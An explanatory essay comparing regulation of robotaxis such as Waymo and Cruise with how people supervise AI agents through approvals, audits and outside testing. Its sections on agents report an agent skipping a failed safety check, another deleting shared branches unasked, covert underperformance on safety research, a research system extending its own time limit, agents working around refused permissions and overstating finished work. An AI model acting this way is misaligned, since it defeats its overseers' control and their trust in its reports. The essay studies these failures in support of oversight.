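A San Francisco power cut in December 2025 caused a different kind of failure. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises a Fast Company investigation based on hundreds of pages of city records. A substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers and turned off traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many stopped and asked remote staff for help, and the staff couldn't handle all the requests.

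Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone with the company.

Driverless cars can endanger other people when hundreds of them stop at once because their software is unsure. A company might still regard stopping as the safe response, since a stationary car is unlikely to injure its passengers. A crash rate would not include a patient's death in an ambulance delayed by the stopped cars. Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would also miss the problem, because remote staff run short only when many cars need help at the same time.

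### The dispute over remote assistants

In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey objected that the assistants might be using out-of-date information, that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers, and that nobody knew whether the workers held American driving licences. Waymo replied that its assistants respond to requests from the cars and offer guidance but do not drive them. It later told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

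Waymo's distinction between remote drivers and remote advisers matters because a driver would need a fast, reliable connection to brake in time, while an adviser can help a stationary car over a slower one. But an adviser's mistake can still be dangerous. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of the January 2026 incident in Austin, a Waymo car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether a school bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus.

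That case suggests the assistants' location matters less than their error rate. If a car acts on human advice, the evidence for its safety has to cover the people as well as the software. A regulator would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait for it, and how often the advice is wrong. It could test assistants on recorded scenes with known correct answers.

A regulator would also need to know what happens when many cars need remote help at once. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise said its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need 30 assistants on average. If a power cut made half the cars ask for help at the same time, it would need 500. A company could hardly keep that many assistants on standby, so its cars have to be able to get out of the way without them.

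### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Regulators also depend on companies to tell them what happened. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise later lost its permits after failing to tell regulators what had happened.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

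The next day Cruise staff met regulators. Many employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings did not mention it. They relied on a full video to show it, but connection problems interrupted playback at some meetings. The DMV maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its initial report to NHTSA, and its statements to journalists emphasised the human driver, who had fled.

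The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the complete video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November.

A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It separately paid $500,000 after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited the time and money needed to expand in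 a competitive market, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

Cruise's omission concealed the most useful fact about the crash, which was that the software moved the car with the woman underneath it. Another driver caused the first impact, and a careful human might also have hit her. Moving the car afterwards was a separate fault, which every Cruise car running that software might have shared. A regulator who knew only about the impact would have had little reason to stop the fleet.

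Permission to drive has to depend on candid reporting as well as good driving. Regulators can make concealment harder by requiring companies to preserve and hand over all video and sensor data after a serious crash, and by protecting employees who report omissions. Evidence from school buses, police officers and passengers' phones is valuable partly because the company doesn't control it. To its credit, Waymo disclosed in its November recall report that three cars had entered closed lanes after its latest change, even though this made the change look inadequate.

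### Three ways to give permission

California, the US federal government and Britain ask companies for different evidence before their cars carry passengers.

| System | Before a driverless service starts | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use, plus separate approval to carry passengers | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
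| US federal | Companies certify that their vehicles meet federal standards | NHTSA can investigate, order a recall and impose fines |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses its operator | The government can restrict, suspend or withdraw permission |

California issues permits in stages, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may carry passengers. Staged permits let the state learn from a small service before it allows a larger one. They also let it withdraw permission for one kind of road. The November restriction barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on the streets where its evidence is strongest.

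Companies provide most of the evidence for a permit, and must certify that they have tested their cars and consider them safe. The DMV does not give each software version its own driving test. Police have no driver to ticket when an empty car breaks a traffic rule, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance. These notices give the DMV another source of evidence about mistakes that do not cause crashes.

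Federal law deals with safety defects mainly after cars are on the road. Car makers certify that their vehicles meet standards for features such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA doesn't approve each model before sale. None of these standards covers whether software can drive. If a company finds a safety defect, it must report it and provide a remedy. Companies can therefore deploy improvements quickly, without waiting for an official to examine each one. But if a company is wrong about whether a remedy works, the mistake may not be discovered until the next failure on the road.

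Britain has chosen to examine more of the evidence in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles aimed at making roads safer overall and these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver.

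The standard of a careful and competent driver is hard to apply to crash rates, for the same reason that a comparison with sober drivers is hard, but assessors can apply it to particular mistakes. Such a driver would not ignore a line of cones or pass a school bus that was letting children off, so a car that does either falls short even if nobody is hurt.

The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives. A car that may travel with nobody in charge inside also needs a licensed operator, so the authorities can set requirements for remote staff. It can be a crime for companies and their managers to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if the deception leads to a death or serious injury. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. Cruise would therefore have faced a greater legal risk in Britain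 for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, though no law can guarantee that a regulator will find out what a company has hidden.

This system is too new to have a track record. The authorities licensed services in London in August 2026, before the whole Act was in effect. The government planned to finish bringing it into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act includes a separate permit scheme for taxi-like services, which need the consent of the local licensing authority (in London, Transport for London). Whether British officials will spot faults that American ones missed depends on which tests they require and how readily they restrict a popular service.

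### How fast approval should be

The argument for faster approval is strongest on streets like those where Waymo already has a long record. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If another fleet of the same size replaced 4 million miles of human driving a week on similar streets, it would prevent about 12 injury crashes a week, so each month of unnecessary delay would result in more than 50 additional injury crashes. The benefit would be smaller if some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, or if the cars drove many extra miles empty.

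Freeway bans also have drawbacks, because passengers may face longer trips on ordinary streets, which have more intersections, or choose a human driver. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco argues that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He sees the suspension as a chance to improve the technology.

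There are better reasons to be cautious about letting driverless cars back on freeways. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on other roads, so driverless cars have less room to improve on human driving there. Road workers would bear much of the risk from another failed fix. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to return early. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who welcomed California's firmer approach, notes that freeways are important for reaching airports, a large part of the potential business.

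Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, thinks driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers. Most Americans also want more regulation, but a high standard could keep cars off the road even if they are safer than human drivers. A sensible compromise is to require strong evidence about new hazards without making a company prove again what it has already shown. To return to freeways, Waymo would have to show that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles, but not prove again that they can stay in lane.

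Regulators can also limit how many cars use a new permission at first. Suppose a fleet meets 200 freeway closures a night and wrongly enters one in 1,000, or about one every five nights. If engineers take ten nights to diagnose the fault after the first incident, about two more incidents will happen before they finish. With a tenth as many cars, the first incident would take about 50 nights to appear, but on average only 0.2 more would follow before the engineers diagnosed the fault.

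Permission to drive can be extended to new passengers as well as new roads. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that in December 2026 Waymo opened its service to unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 17 in six more cities. The cars' crash record still applies, but it cannot show what a 13-year-old will do if the car stops in a flooded street and remote staff do not answer. Waymo could test that in supervised drills before a real emergency happens.

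## How people check the work of AI agents

A robotaxi does one job, so researchers can compare its crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. An AI agent might repair a program, book a flight and reorganise a company's files, and nobody has a comparable measure for such varied work. An agent's errors can also be hard to spot, because a wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks much like a right one. Other drivers, the police or an insurer may notice a robotaxi's mistake, but the only person who inspects an agent's work is often the user who asked for it.

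*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a silent error in a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average speed for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer.

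Suppose three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second. An agent that measures only the middle one reports the correct average, 10. If the next three move at 4, 7 and 16, the agent reports 7, but the average is 9. A user who had checked only the first answer would have had no warning of this error.

Agents also do things that nobody asked for. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives examples adapted from an internal log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another agent failed a safety check while releasing software, so it tried again with an instruction to skip the check. Both actions served the user's goal, which makes such errors harder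 to spot than an obvious malfunction.

### How users give agents more freedom

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. At the time, the agent asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a message.)

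Users may stop paying attention, like drivers who get used to driver assistance, or they may have found a better way to supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, describes a change of strategy. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is not necessarily less supervision.

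The figures fit both explanations, because neither approvals nor interruptions measure how much harm users fail to prevent. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing information or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder lists five reasons, and none is to stop a dangerous action. Experienced users may well be better at guiding the agent's work, but these reasons are little evidence that they would stop a harmful command, which can finish before anyone has read it.

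Automatic approval may have risen partly because users had to change a setting to turn approvals off, and new users may not have known how. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the agent, so they may have trusted it more from the start. The same may be true of robotaxi riders.

Users with well-calibrated trust would give an agent more freedom on tasks where it is reliable and its errors do little harm, but there are only weak signs that users do this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 software developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2%. On average, then, an agent's freedom seems to depend more on the developer than on the activity.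 Most of the variation was unexplained, however, and some of it may come from developers who adjust to the task in their own ways.

### How often people stop a dangerous action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people check single actions. A research firm gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work to do with an agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

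In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. Users look harder at plans and reject 39% of those the agent presents. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, and the user reads one plan instead of dozens of commands. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of mind.

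The testers worked in a test environment, so a destructive command would not have harmed their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get through more requests. Anthropic also had a product to justify, because it was replacing permission requests with an automated check as the default. That check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

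An independently funded experiment had better results, though still poor ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action as it came up. A second group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. A third group had an AI model approve some actions for them. The table shows how often people in the first two groups approved the seven unrequested actions when the assistant asked for permission.

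| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
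| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Some of these approvals were reasonable. A call to the airport does little harm, and excluding it lowers the first group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. Surprisingly, setting rules left people less protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the requests that followed. Perhaps they felt that having rules already protected them. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. The rules that forbade an action blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

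In Yan's study, the group that decided on every request refused 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's professional testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, had reason to refuse more than a third of them, and were told plainly what each would do. Someone using a coding agent may see hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless and many of them hard to read.

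Unclear approval requests also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on their files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever the script contains.

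People also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every request also uses some of a reviewer's attention, so an agent that asks 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

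### Whether reviewers relax over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for public software projects. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

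Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for why reviewers became more approving of AI agents' code. Reviewers may have learned that the code was good, had too much to review, or stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, partly because the people who became more approving were also the ones who commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, because it would leave less to comment on. The reviews date from 2025, when developers were updating all the main agents in the study, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. Workload may also have contributed, as the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. A clearer test would give the same reviewers code with known faults at the start and end of a year, and count how many faults they found each time.

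Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without checking them closely. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Developers can inspect the code afterwards, but an agent can read a password file or send data elsewhere without leaving any trace in the code.

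Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

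For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. These figures rely on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, which may be flattering.

Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. Someone may click "allow" fifty times because they are tired or late for a deadline, and software that learned from those clicks to stop asking would make the permission permanent.

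### What a person in the loop needs

Companies and governments often respond to the risks of agents by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the agent and can stop it. Passi and Singh argue that this works only if the person understands the agent's limits, can see what it is doing, can control it and can step in before it does damage. Developers tend to concentrate on the last of these, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, but the button is of little use if the person cannot tell when to press it.

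People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work, which Passi and Singh call steering, monitoring and auditing. A user steers an agent by giving it instructions and limits before it starts. If she gives too few, the agent has to guess what she wants, but if she spells out every step, she has done much of the work herself.

Monitoring is difficult because agents act faster than people can read. A researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory found a partial solution for a task about leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions one line should rise as the other falls. By glancing at the graph, the researcher can catch some serious mistakes before the agent builds on them. The researcher would not notice if the agent had attached every label one video frame late, because the graph would still look plausible.

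Auditing gives people more time to check an agent's work, but the records can be very long. In one test, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log contained 7,230 words and would take about half an hour to read, while a user could have looked up the answer in less time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that long use of agents can weaken the skills needed to supervise them, which extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which poor oversight affects how developers train later systems. If a developer trained an agent on users' approvals, for example, careless approvals would reinforce bad work.

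Both works assign much of the responsibility to the companies that build and deploy agents. Otherwise, users can become what Elish called moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they could not prevent. An organisation should therefore give its overseers training, time, authority and access to the agent's records, although neither work tests how many more errors overseers would then catch.

### Checks that still work as agents do more

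Nobody can carefully review every action of an agent that takes thousands, but people can choose what to check. A plan is a good place to start, because a misunderstanding is easy to correct before the agent has done anything. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), compared with 34% for risky commands. But an agent may not follow its plan. The fruit-fly agent, for example, could have presented a perfect plan and still measured only one fly. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

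Testing the result takes the same effort whether the agent took ten steps or ten thousand. Someone other than the agent should design the test, because an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in each. The tests should also vary. For example, a second recording with different flies would probably have exposed the shortcut. Some work, such as a legal argument or a ten-year forecast, has no quick test, so a person has to examine the reasoning.

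A person's approval is most valuable just before a step that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and five are irreversible, asking only about those five removes 99% of the requests. If that kept the reviewer as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, she would stop 17% of dangerous actions instead of 5%. That is still poor, so the request also has to show her what will change, and she needs enough time to look.

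Software must also identify which actions to refer to the user. Yan built an AI tool to sort agents' actions by their consequences. In a simulation, rules that forbade a kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. If an agent never needs to take an action, removing its ability to do so is safer than asking the user for approval. For example, an agent without access to a company's bank account cannot empty it, even if the user is inattentive.

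Logs and backups help people correct the errors they did not prevent. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited agents' actions, though 58% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted lasting records. The agent should not be able to edit its own log. Backups cannot reverse a leak, and they can restore deleted data only if someone notices the deletion in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days cannot recover its customer records if it discovers 40 days later that an agent deleted them.

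Auditors can use the logs to study a sample of finished tasks. Suppose an agent completes 2,000 tasks a month and 2% contain a hidden error. In about 11 hours, an auditor could glance at every task for 20 seconds or study 60 of them for 11 minutes each. If she notices 5% of errors at a glance and 80% when she studies a task, she finds on average two errors a month by glancing and one by studying.

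Studying a sample is still the better use of her time. The true error rate is 2%, and she would estimate it at about 1.6% from the sample but only 0.1% from glancing. She would also learn how the errors happened, so that someone could fix the cause. With only 60 tasks a month, she would find no errors in 38% of months, so she should combine several months before drawing a conclusion.

### What an agent reports about its own work

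Users have less to check when an agent asks about what is unclear and reports its failures accurately. According to The Decoder, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and sometimes to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). Such questions direct users' attention to the decisions that need it, but they do not help with errors that the agent fails to detect.

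Agents also overstate what they have done. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without reporting it.

How an agent responds to a limit is also evidence of whether people can rely on it. In 2024 an automated research system from Sakana AI hit a time limit and tried to extend it instead of making its experiment faster. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent had stopped asking for permission after several refusals and carried on another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. When a user refuses to let an agent open a password file, the software should let the user say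 whether the agent may look for another way or must do nothing that requires a password.

An auditor can check an AI agent's report against logs and results, because the report alone does not count as verification. If she examines 50 randomly chosen tasks that the agent reported as complete, and all of them are, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of the agent's completion reports are false. She should treat a false report as more serious than an ordinary mistake, because it casts doubt on all the unchecked reports.

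### How much freedom developers plan to allow

Some AI developers have published rules on how their models should treat human control. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and priorities the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight and says it expects to give the model more autonomy as trust is established. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

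The two documents would probably lead to similar behaviour today, since both require a model to accept correction. They differ more in what they imply for later models. Under Anthropic's approach, an agent with a good record can gain more freedom, much as a robotaxi company gains permission to use more roads. This avoids wasting the abilities of a trustworthy system, but someone has to decide when the system has become trustworthy, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in that decision. Microsoft's ranking is simpler to apply and makes wishful thinking less likely, but an agent following it will sometimes abandon useful work because of a rule that did not fit the case.

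Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication, and a developer that does train a model on such rules still has to check whether the training worked.

### Outside testing of AI developers

Users can check their own agent's work, but they cannot test how the underlying model behaves in situations they have never encountered. Developers can run such tests, but they have reasons to interpret the results generously. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would have the developers of the most advanced models publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of those reports.

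According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Evaluators could not have financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning them would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. Assignment matters because an evaluator who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to please it. The government could also block risky models.

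Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could give evaluators time to find problems before the model influenced its successor.

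When Amodei made his June proposals, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. Limiting the rules to the most advanced models would spare most small companies, and public funding for evaluators could help the rest. Suspicion about Anthropic's motives is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it does not make independent tests less informative.

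Evaluators inside an AI company could examine training records and incidents that never reach the public. Because a model may behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, the evaluators would also need to study records of its real work. They could not examine every set of files, passwords and accounts that users later connect to the model, so a business that gives an agent access to its payroll would still have to test that setup itself.
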